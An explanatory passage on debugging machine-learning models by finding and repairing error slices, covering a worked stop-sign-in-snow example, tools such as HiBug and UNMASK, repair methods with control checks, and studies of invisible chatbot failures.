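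The approximation is unreliable for samples of only ten or fifteen images. A developer who tests several hypotheses should also correct for multiple testing, but this now widens the intervals only modestly. For ten hypotheses, the Bonferroni correction replaces 1.96 with 2.81, which makes each interval about 43% wider.

### A worked case: stop signs in snow

Suppose a company's debugging tool returns a slice of 20 dash-cam photos in which the detector mostly missed the stop sign. Many of the photos show snow, so a developer writes the description "stop signs in snowy environments". A photo matches if snow is visible on the ground or on the sign, and the smallest gap worth fixing is 20 points. A colleague who can't see the detector's output then goes to company footage that the tool never searched and draws 200 stop signs at random as the reference and 100 that match the description. The numbers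 are invented.

| Photos | Number | Signs found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: all stop signs | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| First sample: snowy environments | 100 | 76 | 76% |
| First sample, snow on the sign | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| First sample, no snow on the sign | 70 | 64 | 91% |
| Second sample: snow on the sign | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Second sample: snowy scene, no snow on the sign | 60 | 55 | 92% |

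In the first sample, the gap is 14 points, with an interval from about 5 to 23. The detector almost certainly does worse in snow, but the interval includes 20, so the developer can't yet decide whether to keep or drop the hypothesis. Most of the signs the detector misses have snow on them. When a sign is clear of snow, the detector does as well in snowy scenes as it does overall.

The developer narrows the description to "stop signs partly covered by snow". The model's 40% accuracy on this group is not yet a fair measurement, because the developer chose the group after seeing the errors. So the colleague draws a second sample from unused footage, with 60 partly covered signs and, as counter-examples, 60 uncovered signs in snowy scenes.

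Accuracy on the covered signs is now 50%, higher than before but still very low. The gap is 40 points, with an interval from about 27 to 53, so the developer keeps the narrower hypothesis. If the detector had found 51 of the 60 covered signs, the gap would have been 5 points, with an interval from about −5 to 15, and the developer would have dropped the hypothesis.

Given the counter-examples, the company should look for signs with snow on them, because footage of snowy streets would mostly show signs that the detector already finds. The company still can't tell whether the detector fails because its training data contained few signs with snow on them or because the snow hides the letters.

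## Finding out why a slice fails

If a detector misses snow-covered stop signs because its training data held too few of them, adding more photos should help. More photos will do little if the snow hides too much of each sign, and the company may then need another source of information, such as a map of known signs. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) therefore advises developers to investigate the likely causes of a failure before choosing a remedy.

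### Four possible causes

| Cause | Evidence for it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | The group is scarce in training, and the model does well on more common groups of similar difficulty | More examples of the group |
| A spurious feature | The model favours one label when the feature is present, even where that label is wrong | Examples that break the link between feature and label |
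| Wrong labels | People who relabel a sample disagree with the recorded labels | Corrected labels |
| An inherently hard input | People and other models fail on the same inputs | Better sensors, or a person who takes the doubtful cases |

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes groups on which a model does worse than it could from groups on which even the best possible model would do worse than on other groups. Better training can help only with the first kind of group. A slice can also fail for several reasons at once. For example, snowy signs may be both scarce in the training data and hard to see.

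Scarcity is easy to measure once the training set has tags, but by itself it is weak evidence of why a slice fails. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) tested whether groups that were scarce in a model's earlier training gained more when they got a larger share of the fine-tuning data. In two medical datasets, the correlation between a group's original share and its sensitivity to the change was close to zero (0.06 and −0.10). In a dataset of online comments, it was 0.59, with a p-value of 0.053 from only 12 groups, so the relationship could well be real.

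Copying scarce examples isn't a reliable test either. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (2024), oversampling female patients did not remove the performance gap between the sexes. This result doesn't rule out scarcity as the cause, because oversampling adds no new information about women. Only records from new patients could show whether more data would help.

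Wrong labels can do more damage to some groups than to others. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025) describes an experiment that marked 25% of one group's disease cases as healthy in the training data and then tested the models on correct labels. Accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group when the models could easily tell the two groups apart. When they had difficulty doing so, accuracy did not fall significantly, because they still learned what the disease looked like from the other group's correct labels.

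That experiment could measure the damage because its test labels were correct. If a validation set has the same mistakes as the training set, a model that has learned them will look accurate. If only the validation labels are wrong, the model may be right and the error slice may not exist. To check, someone who can't see the model's predictions should relabel a random sample of the slice, including images the model supposedly got right.

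### When several models fail on the same slices

Running other models on a slice can help identify inherently hard inputs. In the HiBug2 paper, Chen and colleagues listed each model's worst 10% of slices and measured how much the lists overlapped. Two random lists of this size would share about 10% of their slices.

| Task | Models | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Four different detectors | 86% |
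| Pose estimation | Four sizes of the same model | 73% |
| Image classification | ResNet18, CLIP and BLIP | 31% |

Chen and colleagues infer that detectors share failures because some objects are inherently hard to detect, whereas classification failures depend more on the training data. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in too many ways for the overlaps in their failures to establish it.

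Three of the four detectors were trained on the same dataset, COCO, so gaps in that data could make them fail on the same slices. The fourth, YOLOv8, was trained on street scenes from KITTI. If 86% is the average over all six pairs of detectors, YOLOv8 must have shared at least 72% of its worst slices with the others on average, even if those three agreed perfectly. This overlap supports difficulty as the explanation, although the same kinds of car or pedestrian could be scarce in both datasets.

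The pose models provide little evidence about the cause because they had the same design and training data. The classifiers differed in both. ResNet18 was trained on 500 photos of each kind of bear, while CLIP and BLIP classified the bears without any training on that dataset. Their low overlap could therefore come from differences in data, design or method.

The measures also differed. For detection, Chen and colleagues measured how well the predicted box fits the object, which can vary gradually. Classification accuracy counts each image as right or wrong, so it is noisier on a slice of ten images, which reduces the overlap between lists. Slices also share images, so a few heavily obscured cars could put dozens of the same slices on every detector's list.

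A cleaner experiment would train one design on several datasets and several designs on one dataset. A simpler test for a single slice is to run other detectors on it. If one of them finds 90% of the snowy signs without unusually many false alarms, the signs are visible enough to detect. If they all fail, the signs may be inherently hard to detect, or the detectors' training sets may all have contained too few of them.

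### HiBug's two rules

The original HiBug assigns causes automatically, with one rule for rare cases and one for spurious correlations. It calculates the error rate on the validation images that match a description. If the error rate is high and the description is uncommon in the training set, HiBug reports a rare case.

For a spurious correlation, it calculates a conditional probability on the validation set:

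P(prediction | description)

HiBug calculates the share of images matching a description that get a particular prediction, and reports a correlation if that share exceeds a user-set threshold α. For the real lipstick classifier, HiBug listed "sad" and "pensive" as rare cases and reported that the model linked "female" with wearing lipstick. The gender finding was correct, because Chen and colleagues had planted that bias.

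HiBug has no rule for wrong labels or hard inputs, so it would classify a scarce group with either problem as a rare case. A group such as men with lipstick can also satisfy both rules, and HiBug would then report both causes without showing how much each contributed to the failures.

Chen and colleagues tested the rules on dcbench, a collection of models with planted faults. Of 457 models whose predictions correlated above 0.7 with a planted feature, HiBug identified the right attribute for 84.9% and the exact tag, or a synonym, for 72.6%. It also named the rare case, or a narrower version of it, for 80.8% of 99 models with planted rare cases. These are good results for finding a fault that exists, but every model in each test had the fault in question, so the tests could not measure how often HiBug reports a fault in a model without one.

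### Testing the correlation rule on the lipstick photos

The invented lipstick data shows how the rule could raise a false alarm. The model predicts "no lipstick" for 484 of the 500 men (96.8%), so HiBug would report a spurious correlation at a threshold of 0.8. However, 480 of the men wear no lipstick, so HiBug would also report one for a perfect model, which would predict "no lipstick" for 96% of the men.

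A correlation coefficient, which Chen and colleagues used to select the dcbench models, would have a similar problem. Gender has a correlation of 0.81 with the model's predictions but 0.77 with the true labels, so a perfect model would still exceed a threshold of 0.7.

It is more informative to compare men and women who have the same true label:

| True label | Men predicted "no lipstick" | Women predicted "no lipstick" |
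|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 14 of 20 (70.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| No lipstick | 470 of 480 (97.9%) | 60 of 100 (60.0%) |

The model misses the lipstick on 70% of the men who wear it but only 5% of the women who do. A perfect model would miss none in either group, no matter how unevenly lipstick is distributed between them. The model's errors on people without lipstick are mostly on women, which also fits the model using gender as a shortcut for detecting lipstick.

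A shortage of men with lipstick in training could explain the 70% without any shortcut, but it wouldn't explain why the model predicts lipstick for so many women who wear none. Those women may also have been scarce in training. When both groups are scarce, gender predicts the label well, so relying on gender improves training accuracy. To separate the causes, the developer could check a group that is equally scarce but fits the shortcut, such as women with both lipstick and a hat. If the model does well on them, scarcity alone probably isn't the problem.

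### Why association is not reliance

Even a large difference within each label doesn't prove that the model relies on gender. Suppose most of the women wear eye makeup and few of the men do. A model that relied on eye makeup would also miss lipstick on men and predict it for women who aren't wearing lipstick. The developer could compare only men and women who wear no eye makeup, but each additional attribute held fixed this way leaves fewer photos to compare.

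Sometimes two features always occur together, so their effects can't be compared. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary translation dataset in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. If part of a model responds to these people, the developer can't tell from the data whether it responds to their profession or their gender. That requires other examples, such as female doctors or men with other jobs. Heatmaps and concept scores can suggest which feature to test, but they may also point to one that the model ignores.

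A counterfactual test changes the suspected feature, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the prediction changes. Suppose the developer takes 100 photos of women with lipstick and edits each face to look male, but keeps the original mouth. As a control, the developer changes the hair colour in a second set of copies, again keeping the original mouths.

| Version of the photos | "Lipstick" predictions out of 100 |
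|---|---|
| Original | 95 |
| Control: different hair colour | 92 |
| Face edited to look male | 41 |

The edited faces get 51 fewer "lipstick" predictions than the controls, although the lipstick is identical. The model must be responding to something else that the edit changed. If the controls had also dropped to about 41, the likely cause would be the editing itself, which can leave blurred edges or odd textures.

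The result still doesn't show which part of the face matters, because an image editor may alter the jaw, eyebrows and eye makeup at once. Separate edits could test each one.

### UNMASK: from suspected patterns to edited text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of test for text classifiers. Its main experiments use two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to classify whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Earlier research had already found shortcuts in these models, so the researchers could check their results against those findings.

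The method, published in August 2026, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that should not matter for the task. For each pattern it writes a description and a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. The program also merges near-duplicates, which left 172 patterns.
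3. A statistical test (Fisher's exact test, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction) looks for patterns that occur unusually often with one label. A pattern must pass again on examples held out from the first test. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.
4. The program takes examples for which the associated label is wrong and checks whether the model still predicts that label more often when the pattern is present. This is the same comparison as the one between women and men without lipstick. All ten patterns passed for both models.
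5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without access to the expected answer. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
6. The program measures how much the edit lowers the model's probability for the associated label. The pattern counts as one the model relies on if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and the p-value is below 0.01.

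The patterns are code, so a developer can run them on every example without the tagging errors that affect image slices. Finding the patterns and generating the edits cost about $10. The table gives five of the ten patterns, and the falls it shows are for BERT. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is associated with its label in the data, and a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall | BERT | RoBERTa |
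|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence has a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 points | Yes | No |
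| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | No | No |

Nine patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the verdicts were the same in all three training runs. The fourth pattern in the table is good evidence that association and reliance can differ. Both models learned from the same data and received the same 78 edited examples, but removing the pattern had almost no effect on RoBERTa.

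The result for the last pattern is less convincing. This pattern has the strongest link with its label, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite its failure on both models as evidence that a strong link doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the pattern. But the test had only 27 edited examples, and the researchers calculated that a test of that size had only a 34% chance of detecting the effect. The average fall was also larger than for two of the patterns that passed on BERT, so the result is better read as undecided.

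As a check on the method, Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on film reviews, where they expected to find no spurious features. The patterns were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which help make a review negative or positive. Of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test, the method flagged none as spurious, so it doesn't flag every word that correlates with a label. The model may still rely on these words, because each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment. If an edit replaces "terrible" with another expression of dislike, the model can use that instead.

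For a classifier of toxic online comments, all ten patterns passed the test. Removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest fall, 66.8 points for BERT. The test can show that a model relies on a feature, but a person still has to decide whether the feature is spurious. Insults may well be what makes a comment toxic, whereas mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, which also had large effects, are much easier to call spurious.

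### What else an edit changes

In one of UNMASK's edits, the original second sentence says that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form" in Nepal because no one knows the style. The edited version says the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The first sentence contradicts both versions, so the label is still correct. The code reports that the negation pattern is gone because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". The edited sentence still contains a negation, so this edit could understate how much the model relies on negation in general.

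The same edit removed three other patterns, including the contrast between "all" and "no". By default, UNMASK removes patterns together when several occur in one example, so the measured fall is an upper bound on what each pattern contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. On toxic comments, they also ran a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, and one of the ten patterns, interjections, failed it for BERT.

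Edits can also change the meaning. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 clearly preserved the correct label. For the sentence pairs, 45 out of 50 did, and the other five were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". After a change like that, a model should be less confident that the pair is a contradiction. If 10% of the edits justifiably lowered confidence by 80 points each, that alone would lower the average by 8 points, about as much as the whole effect for negation words. The actual contribution is probably much smaller, because the changes in meaning were subtle.

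Ravuru and Srivastava don't describe any control edits, which would reword a sentence just as heavily but keep the pattern. Controls would be especially useful here because the edited examples came from the models' training data, and a model may lose confidence when someone rewords a sentence it was trained on. RoBERTa barely responded to some of the edits, which suggests that rewording alone doesn't explain all the falls, but control edits would show how much of each fall it does explain.

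## Repairing the model and checking the repair

A developer who has some evidence of why a slice fails can choose a repair. Most repairs in the published tests improved the model, but adding data chosen without any debugging often gave much of the same improvement.

### Matching the repair to the cause

Adding photos of a failing slice can fix a rare case but may not be enough to remove a spurious feature. Suppose the lipstick classifier's training data had the same proportions as the 1,000 invented validation photos, with lipstick on 80% of the women and 4% of the men. Adding 460 men with lipstick and 300 women without would bring both shares to 50%, and gender would no longer predict the label. Adding only the men would leave lipstick on 80% of the women and 50% of the men, so gender would still help predict the label.

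If the slice's labels are wrong, someone has to correct them in the training data. A developer who can't get new data can give existing examples more weight or retrain only the model's last layer.

When no repair works, the developer can restrict the model's use. Gao and colleagues give the example of self-driving systems that fail in unusual weather, which developers should deploy cautiously once they know about the failure. A restriction has to depend on something the system can detect. For example, a car can detect snow and hand control to the driver, even though it can't detect that it has missed a snow-covered stop sign.

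### How HiBug chooses new images

Labelling costs money, so a developer with a large pool of unlabelled images has to decide which ones to label. Chen and colleagues describe HiBug's method in four steps:

1. HiBug tags the images in the pool, which assigns each one to a slice. It estimates each slice's error rate from the validation set, where the labels are known.
2. It ranks the slices by error rate and works down the list until the chosen slices contain 90% of all validation errors.
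3. It divides the labelling budget among those slices in proportion to their number of errors.
4. Within each slice, it picks the images on which the model is least confident.

The developer then retrains the model on the old and new data together. In this invented example, an animal classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 validation photos, and the developer can afford to label 90 new ones:

| Background | Photos | Errors | Error rate | New photos, HiBug | New photos, random |
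|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 4 |
| Street | 160 | 40 | 25% | 40 | 14 |
| Indoors | 300 | 30 | 10% | 30 | 27 |
| Grass | 500 | 10 | 2% | 0 | 45 |

Snow, street and indoor photos account for 90 of the 100 errors, so HiBug selects no grass photos, whereas random selection would take half its photos from grass. HiBug selects twice as many street photos as snow photos because street photos account for twice as many errors, although the model does worse on snow. A developer who is more worried about snow would have to change the shares by hand.

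Choosing low-confidence images may not suit spurious features, because a model that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong. Missing labels are also a problem when an error slice depends on the label. In the lipstick example, HiBug could sort the pool by gender but not by the lipstick label. Women account for 60 of the 84 errors, so about 71 of 100 new photos would show women and 29 would show men. If the pool had the same proportions as the validation set and confidence made no difference, only about one of those men would be wearing lipstick, compared with two in a random sample of 100 photos. A related tag, such as makeup, could help HiBug find more men wearing lipstick.

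### HiBug's results against random selection

Chen and colleagues compared HiBug with random selection and with coreset selection, which picks images that together cover the variety in the pool. The table shows test-set error rates after retraining. The last column shows how much of HiBug's improvement random selection also achieved.

| Task | New images | Before | Random | Coreset | HiBug | Random's share of the gain |
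|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick, trained from scratch | 8,000 | 9.3% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.3% | 40% |
| Lipstick, pretrained model | 8,000 | 9.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 42% |
| Retail products | 500 | 22.2% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 6.0% | 78% |
| ImageNet10 | 1,000 | 12.7% | 10.8% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 66% |

HiBug had the lowest error rate every time. The retail result is the most striking, but adding 500 random images also cut the error rate there by more than half. Those images enlarged the training set of about 54,000 by less than 1%, so the original training photos probably lacked something that is common in the test photos and that almost any new photos could supply.

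Some of HiBug's margins over other methods are small. On ImageNet10, it beats coreset selection by half a percentage point, or about 10 of the 2,000 test images, and the published table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

These error rates also cover the whole test set. Chen and colleagues had planted a gender shortcut in the lipstick classifier, and a fall in overall error from 9.0% to 7.1% doesn't show that the shortcut weakened. To check whether it did, they would have needed to report accuracy on men with lipstick and women without it.

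### Training on generated images

Chen and colleagues also retrained the ImageNet10 classifier on the images they had generated from class names alone or from HiBug's tags. Its error rate before retraining was 12.7%.

| Generated images added | Class names only | HiBug's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 10.7% |
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | 8.0% |

With 10,000 generated images, prompts containing only class names gave 3.9 of the 4.7 points of improvement. Chen and colleagues point out that 10,000 generated images led to a lower error rate than the 1,000 real photos HiBug had selected (8.0% against 9.8%). But adding only 1,000 images generated from HiBug's prompts left an error rate of 10.7%, which is worse than the selected photos and about the same as 1,000 random photos (10.8%). Generated images may still be worthwhile because they come with labels and cost little to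 make.

That label is wrong if the generator failed to draw what the prompt described. *SafeFix* (2025) looks for rare cases and generates images with their attributes. To catch wrong labels, it proposes filtering the images with a large vision-language model before retraining. If the same model also tagged the slices, it could make the same mistake in both steps, so a person should check a sample.

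### HiBug2's results

In the HiBug2 paper, Chen and colleagues repaired one model for each of three tasks. They selected extra images from the slices with the lowest scores, using the same rule for HiBug and HiBug2, so the difference between the tools comes from their slices. The scores are accuracy for classification and average precision for the other two tasks, both out of 100 and averaged over five runs on a separate test set.

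| Task | Extra images | Before | Random | HiBug | HiBug2 | Random's share of HiBug2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (bears) | 500 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 63% |
| Pose estimation | 1,240 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 41% |
| Object detection | 500 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 13% |

The paper reports relative improvements, so its "+7.6%" for classification is a gain of 5.9 points. Random images account for 3.7 of those points. Targeting made the most difference in detection, where random images added 0.4 points and HiBug2's images added 3.2. HiBug2 beat the original HiBug by 0.7 to 1.0 points on all three tasks.

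A narrow repair can also do harm. Fine-tuning the bear classifier on 20 photos of white, sitting teddy bears lowered its accuracy on unrelated error slices. The fine-tuning made 20 passes over those photos, and Chen and colleagues think the model overfitted to them.

### AdaVision's repair and its control topics

Gao and colleagues tested for this kind of harm more thoroughly. They took 30 failing topics from AdaVision sessions on bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles, and fine-tuned the classifier ViT-H/14 on 20 images from each topic. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 web images retrieved using only the objects' names. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs for the fine-tuned models.

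| Test images | Before | Generic images | AdaVision's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated topics, new images from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Treated topics, images from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Other failing topics for the same objects | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| Control topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| Five harder test sets, the six treated classes | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

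Training on generic web photos of the same objects accounted for 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on the treated topics, slightly over half. AdaVision's images still had a clear advantage, and they also helped with failures that the researchers had not tried to fix, such as lemons on waffles and curling brooms on ice.

Testing on control topics shows whether the repair has replaced one shortcut with another. The original model often labelled lemon tea as consommé. Training on photos of lemon tea labelled "lemon" should correct this, but the model could learn to label any cup of clear brown liquid "lemon". It would then do well on lemon tea, the treated topic, but start to fail on consommé. Gao and colleagues therefore tested the repaired model on two control topics, consommé and black tea without lemon.

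They chose 19 control topics in this way, each similar to a treated topic but with a different correct label. They tested the model on kitchens with microwaves as the control for bananas on kitchen counters, which it had mistaken for microwaves. The control for witches flying on brooms was witches with cauldrons. Other controls, such as a fireplace with no broom and an empty wine rack, left out the object.

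Average accuracy on these topics barely changed, though the paper reports the accuracy after the repair as 91.9% in one table and 91.2% in another. An average over 19 topics could hide a sharp drop on one of them, so a developer should check each topic separately.

ImageNet accuracy stayed the same partly because of how Gao and colleagues set up the training. In early experiments, they looked for settings that would reduce ImageNet accuracy only slightly, and they chose a low learning rate and little training. They warn that smaller models may forget more of what they learned. Mixing in some of the original training data, or averaging the old and new models' weights, could help prevent this.

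AdaVision's repair is also harder to apply outside classification. When a user marks a missed bicycle as a failure, the mark doesn't include the bicycle's location, so someone has to draw a box around it before a detector can learn from the image.

### Reusing the training data

Some methods repair a model without collecting new data. *AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) compares its own method with several of these. Group DRO needs a group label for each training example, and during training it gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model, then trains a second with extra copies of the training examples that the first misclassified. JTT doesn't need group labels for its training data, but it will also copy mislabelled examples, because the first model's predictions often differ from the wrong labels.

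Retraining the last layer changes only the final step, which turns the network's features into a prediction. This could work for the lipstick classifier if the network already represents lipstick well but gives gender too much weight, but not if it never learned to represent lipstick. *LADDER* (2024) describes a version in which a program, rather than a person, assigns the group labels for each suspected bias. The paper criticises earlier methods for reducing errors in the worst group at the expense of other groups.

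Zhang and colleagues used GH-ESD to decide which training examples to weight more heavily. They had confirmed that a detector did worse on bicycles partly hidden by a person, so they scored the bicycles in the COCO training set by how well they matched that description. They then trained with a version of Group DRO that emphasised the failure-prone bicycles. Average precision and recall for bicycles improved significantly over the baseline. A developer could use this repair as soon as a hypothesis has passed its tests, provided the training set contains enough matching examples.

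Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer of image classifiers with slices from GH-ESD, Domino and FACTS. GH-ESD's slices led to results as good as or better than those of the other tools. For LADDER's slices, they instead trained one classifier per slice and combined the predictions, so the comparison with LADDER doesn't isolate the quality of the slices.

### AIA²: repeated search and repair

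Rao and colleagues' method for text runs for eight rounds of training and searches for slices again after almost every one, because the groups on which a model fails change as it learns. After a warm-up round, it clusters the training examples by their meaning and the model's predictions, and compares the mix of labels in each cluster with that in the whole dataset. A language model then rewrites the hardest examples of any label that is scarce in a cluster, and the method adds the new texts to the training set.

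The lipstick photos show why comparing labels is useful, although AIA² doesn't handle images. Lipstick appears in 42% of the photos, but on 80% of the women and 4% of the men. If the clusters followed gender, the share of "no lipstick" photos would be 38 points lower in the women's cluster than in the full set, and the share of "lipstick" photos would be 38 points lower in the men's. The method would add women without lipstick and men with it, the examples needed to break the shortcut. It would need at least a few of each already in the data, because it only rewrites existing examples.

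Rao and colleagues tested the method on three classification datasets and two datasets in which the model marks names and similar items in text. The table shows the score for the worst group in each dataset, measured by accuracy for classification and F1 for the other two. The last column shows the results when random groups of the same sizes replaced the clusters.

| Dataset | Best of the other methods | AIA² | AIA² with random groups |
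|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster tweets | 71.5 | 71.8 | 70.8 |
| Business reviews | 79.4 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| Hate speech | 56.7 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| Security documents | 60.1 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| Five specialist subjects | 62.5 | 63.8 | 61.1 |

AIA² came first on all five datasets, but its leads of 0.3 to 1.5 points are about as large as the variation between its own runs (standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.9 points). With a different base model, it had the best worst-group score outright on only two datasets. Replacing the clusters with random groups lowered the scores by 0.9 to 2.7 points, which is better evidence that finding slices helps.

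Rao and colleagues also checked whether the method helps where it supplies missing labels, using 39 combinations of company and star rating from the business reviews. Accuracy tended to rise more where the shortage shrank more (a rank correlation of 0.77), but only 16 of the 39 combinations had both a smaller shortage and higher accuracy.

For classification, AIA² filters the generated texts by favouring rewrites that get a similar prediction to the original example. This is a weakness because the originals are the examples the model finds hardest. Its predictions for them may well be wrong, so a matching prediction doesn't confirm that the rewrite has the right label. AIA² also gives its clusters no descriptions, so a developer may end up with a better model without learning what was wrong with it.

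### Checks after a repair

A repaired model should pass four checks before it replaces the old one.

1. **New examples of the slice.** The developer tests both models on matching images that played no part in the search or the repair. Near-copies have to go too. Gao and colleagues removed test images whose CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a training image. A third model, trained on the same number of random new images, shows how much the targeting added.
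2. **Opposite cases.** These are images that resemble the slice but have a different correct label, like AdaVision's control topics. For a spurious feature, they should include examples with the feature and without it, for every label.
3. **Overall accuracy.** The developer compares the models on a random sample of ordinary data and on the slices where the old model did well. Training each version several times shows whether a small drop is more than chance.
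4. **A new search.** The repair may have created error slices that did not exist before, or revealed milder ones that the original failure had overshadowed.

Suppose the company with the stop-sign detector trains it on more signs partly covered by snow. The numbers are invented.

| Test images | Number | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stop signs partly covered by snow | 100 | 50 found | 84 found |
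| Other road signs partly covered by snow | 100 | 3 false alarms | 19 false alarms |
| Random stop signs | 500 | 450 found | 452 found |

The detector now finds far more of the snowy stop signs and does as well as before on stop signs in general. But it mistakes 19 of the 100 other snowy signs for stop signs, which could make a car brake for no reason. It has probably learned to treat snow on a sign as evidence of a stop sign. The company should add correctly labeled images of other kinds of snowy signs to the training data and repeat all four checks.

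Each round of search and repair also makes the validation set less trustworthy, because the developer keeps choosing the changes that improve results on it. The company should therefore keep a final test set that nobody uses until the repairs are finished.

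## Debugging language models and image generators

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a program can count its errors by comparing its predictions with the recorded labels. A chatbot's essay or an image generator's picture has no single right answer, so a person or another model has to judge whether it is acceptable. Developers of these generative models also don't depend on a validation set, because they can write any prompt and look at the output. When a language model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a command line, the mistake may be in one step of a very long transcript.

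Early research mostly avoided these difficulties. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveyed 15 studies in which people used explanations to debug text models. Only two used pre-trained language models, such as BERT. Thirteen involved text classification, partly because ordinary people can easily say which words should matter to a classifier. UNMASK, the 2026 tool that edits text to test for shortcuts, also works on classifiers.

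### Complaints miss many failures

Users' complaints and corrections might seem a cheap source of error labels for a chatbot. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined how many failures these would catch. They had a language model annotate 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 62,557 of the conversations as failures:

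| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the user's reaction | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |

In the most common kind of invisible failure, the user left. In others, the chatbot answered a different question from the one the user meant, or the user accepted a confident wrong answer.

The 79% figure is high partly because many conversations were short. In 63% of all conversations, the user wrote only one message and so never commented on the answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, which is a fairer estimate of how often users stay silent when they could object.

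Complaints can also point to the wrong slice. Visible failures were most associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it break. In creative writing, the typical failure was a plausible text that didn't match what the user wanted, and users didn't remark on it. Suppose a chatbot fails on 20% of requests in each area, and users complain about half of the coding failures but a tenth of the writing failures. The complaint rates would be 10% and 2%, and a developer relying on these rates would conclude that the chatbot was much worse at coding.

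Using an AI judge instead of complaints introduces other errors. When two AI annotators, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read the transcripts directly, they agreed on the type of failure, or its absence, in 86% of cases. Potts and Sudhof then had three models check each conversation for 63 specific signals, such as the user expressing frustration. When the annotators saw only a report of those signals, they agreed in 94% of cases. Some of that increase is unsurprising because both were reading the same report. The two models can also agree on a wrong answer.

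The conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because users had no second message in which to complain. One of the four models, Opus 4.6, also supplied the final labels, so it graded its own answers.

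### Extending a few human labels to a whole slice

A developer who has found one or two failures may suspect a pattern but not have time to read thousands of outputs. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-5, which wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. It also answered that Paris is south of Ulaanbaatar, although Paris is slightly further north. Perhaps the model associates cold places with the north.

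In active slice discovery, a person labels a few examples as inside or outside the suspected slice, and a small classifier learns to predict the rest. A selection rule then chooses which examples the person labels next, and the classifier retrains on the larger set.

The researchers tested this on online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, which already labels groups of comments, such as those about women and those that drew the reaction "disagree". They represented each comment in two ways, one using an embedding from the next-to-last layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B and the other using a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a model's internal numbers into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Because it learns to rebuild the original numbers from the few active features, each feature is more likely to match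 something a person could name, such as a mention of religion.

The researchers also compared three types of selection rule. Uncertainty rules select the examples on which the classifier is least sure, diversity rules select examples unlike one another, and the baseline selects at random. Uncertainty rules needed the fewest labels. The researchers tried three versions (least confidence, entropy and breaking ties), but for a yes-or-no question all three select the examples with a predicted probability closest to 50%.

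The table shows the best results for the "disagree" slice. The support vector machine (SVM) is a simple classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary.

| Representation | Classifier | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
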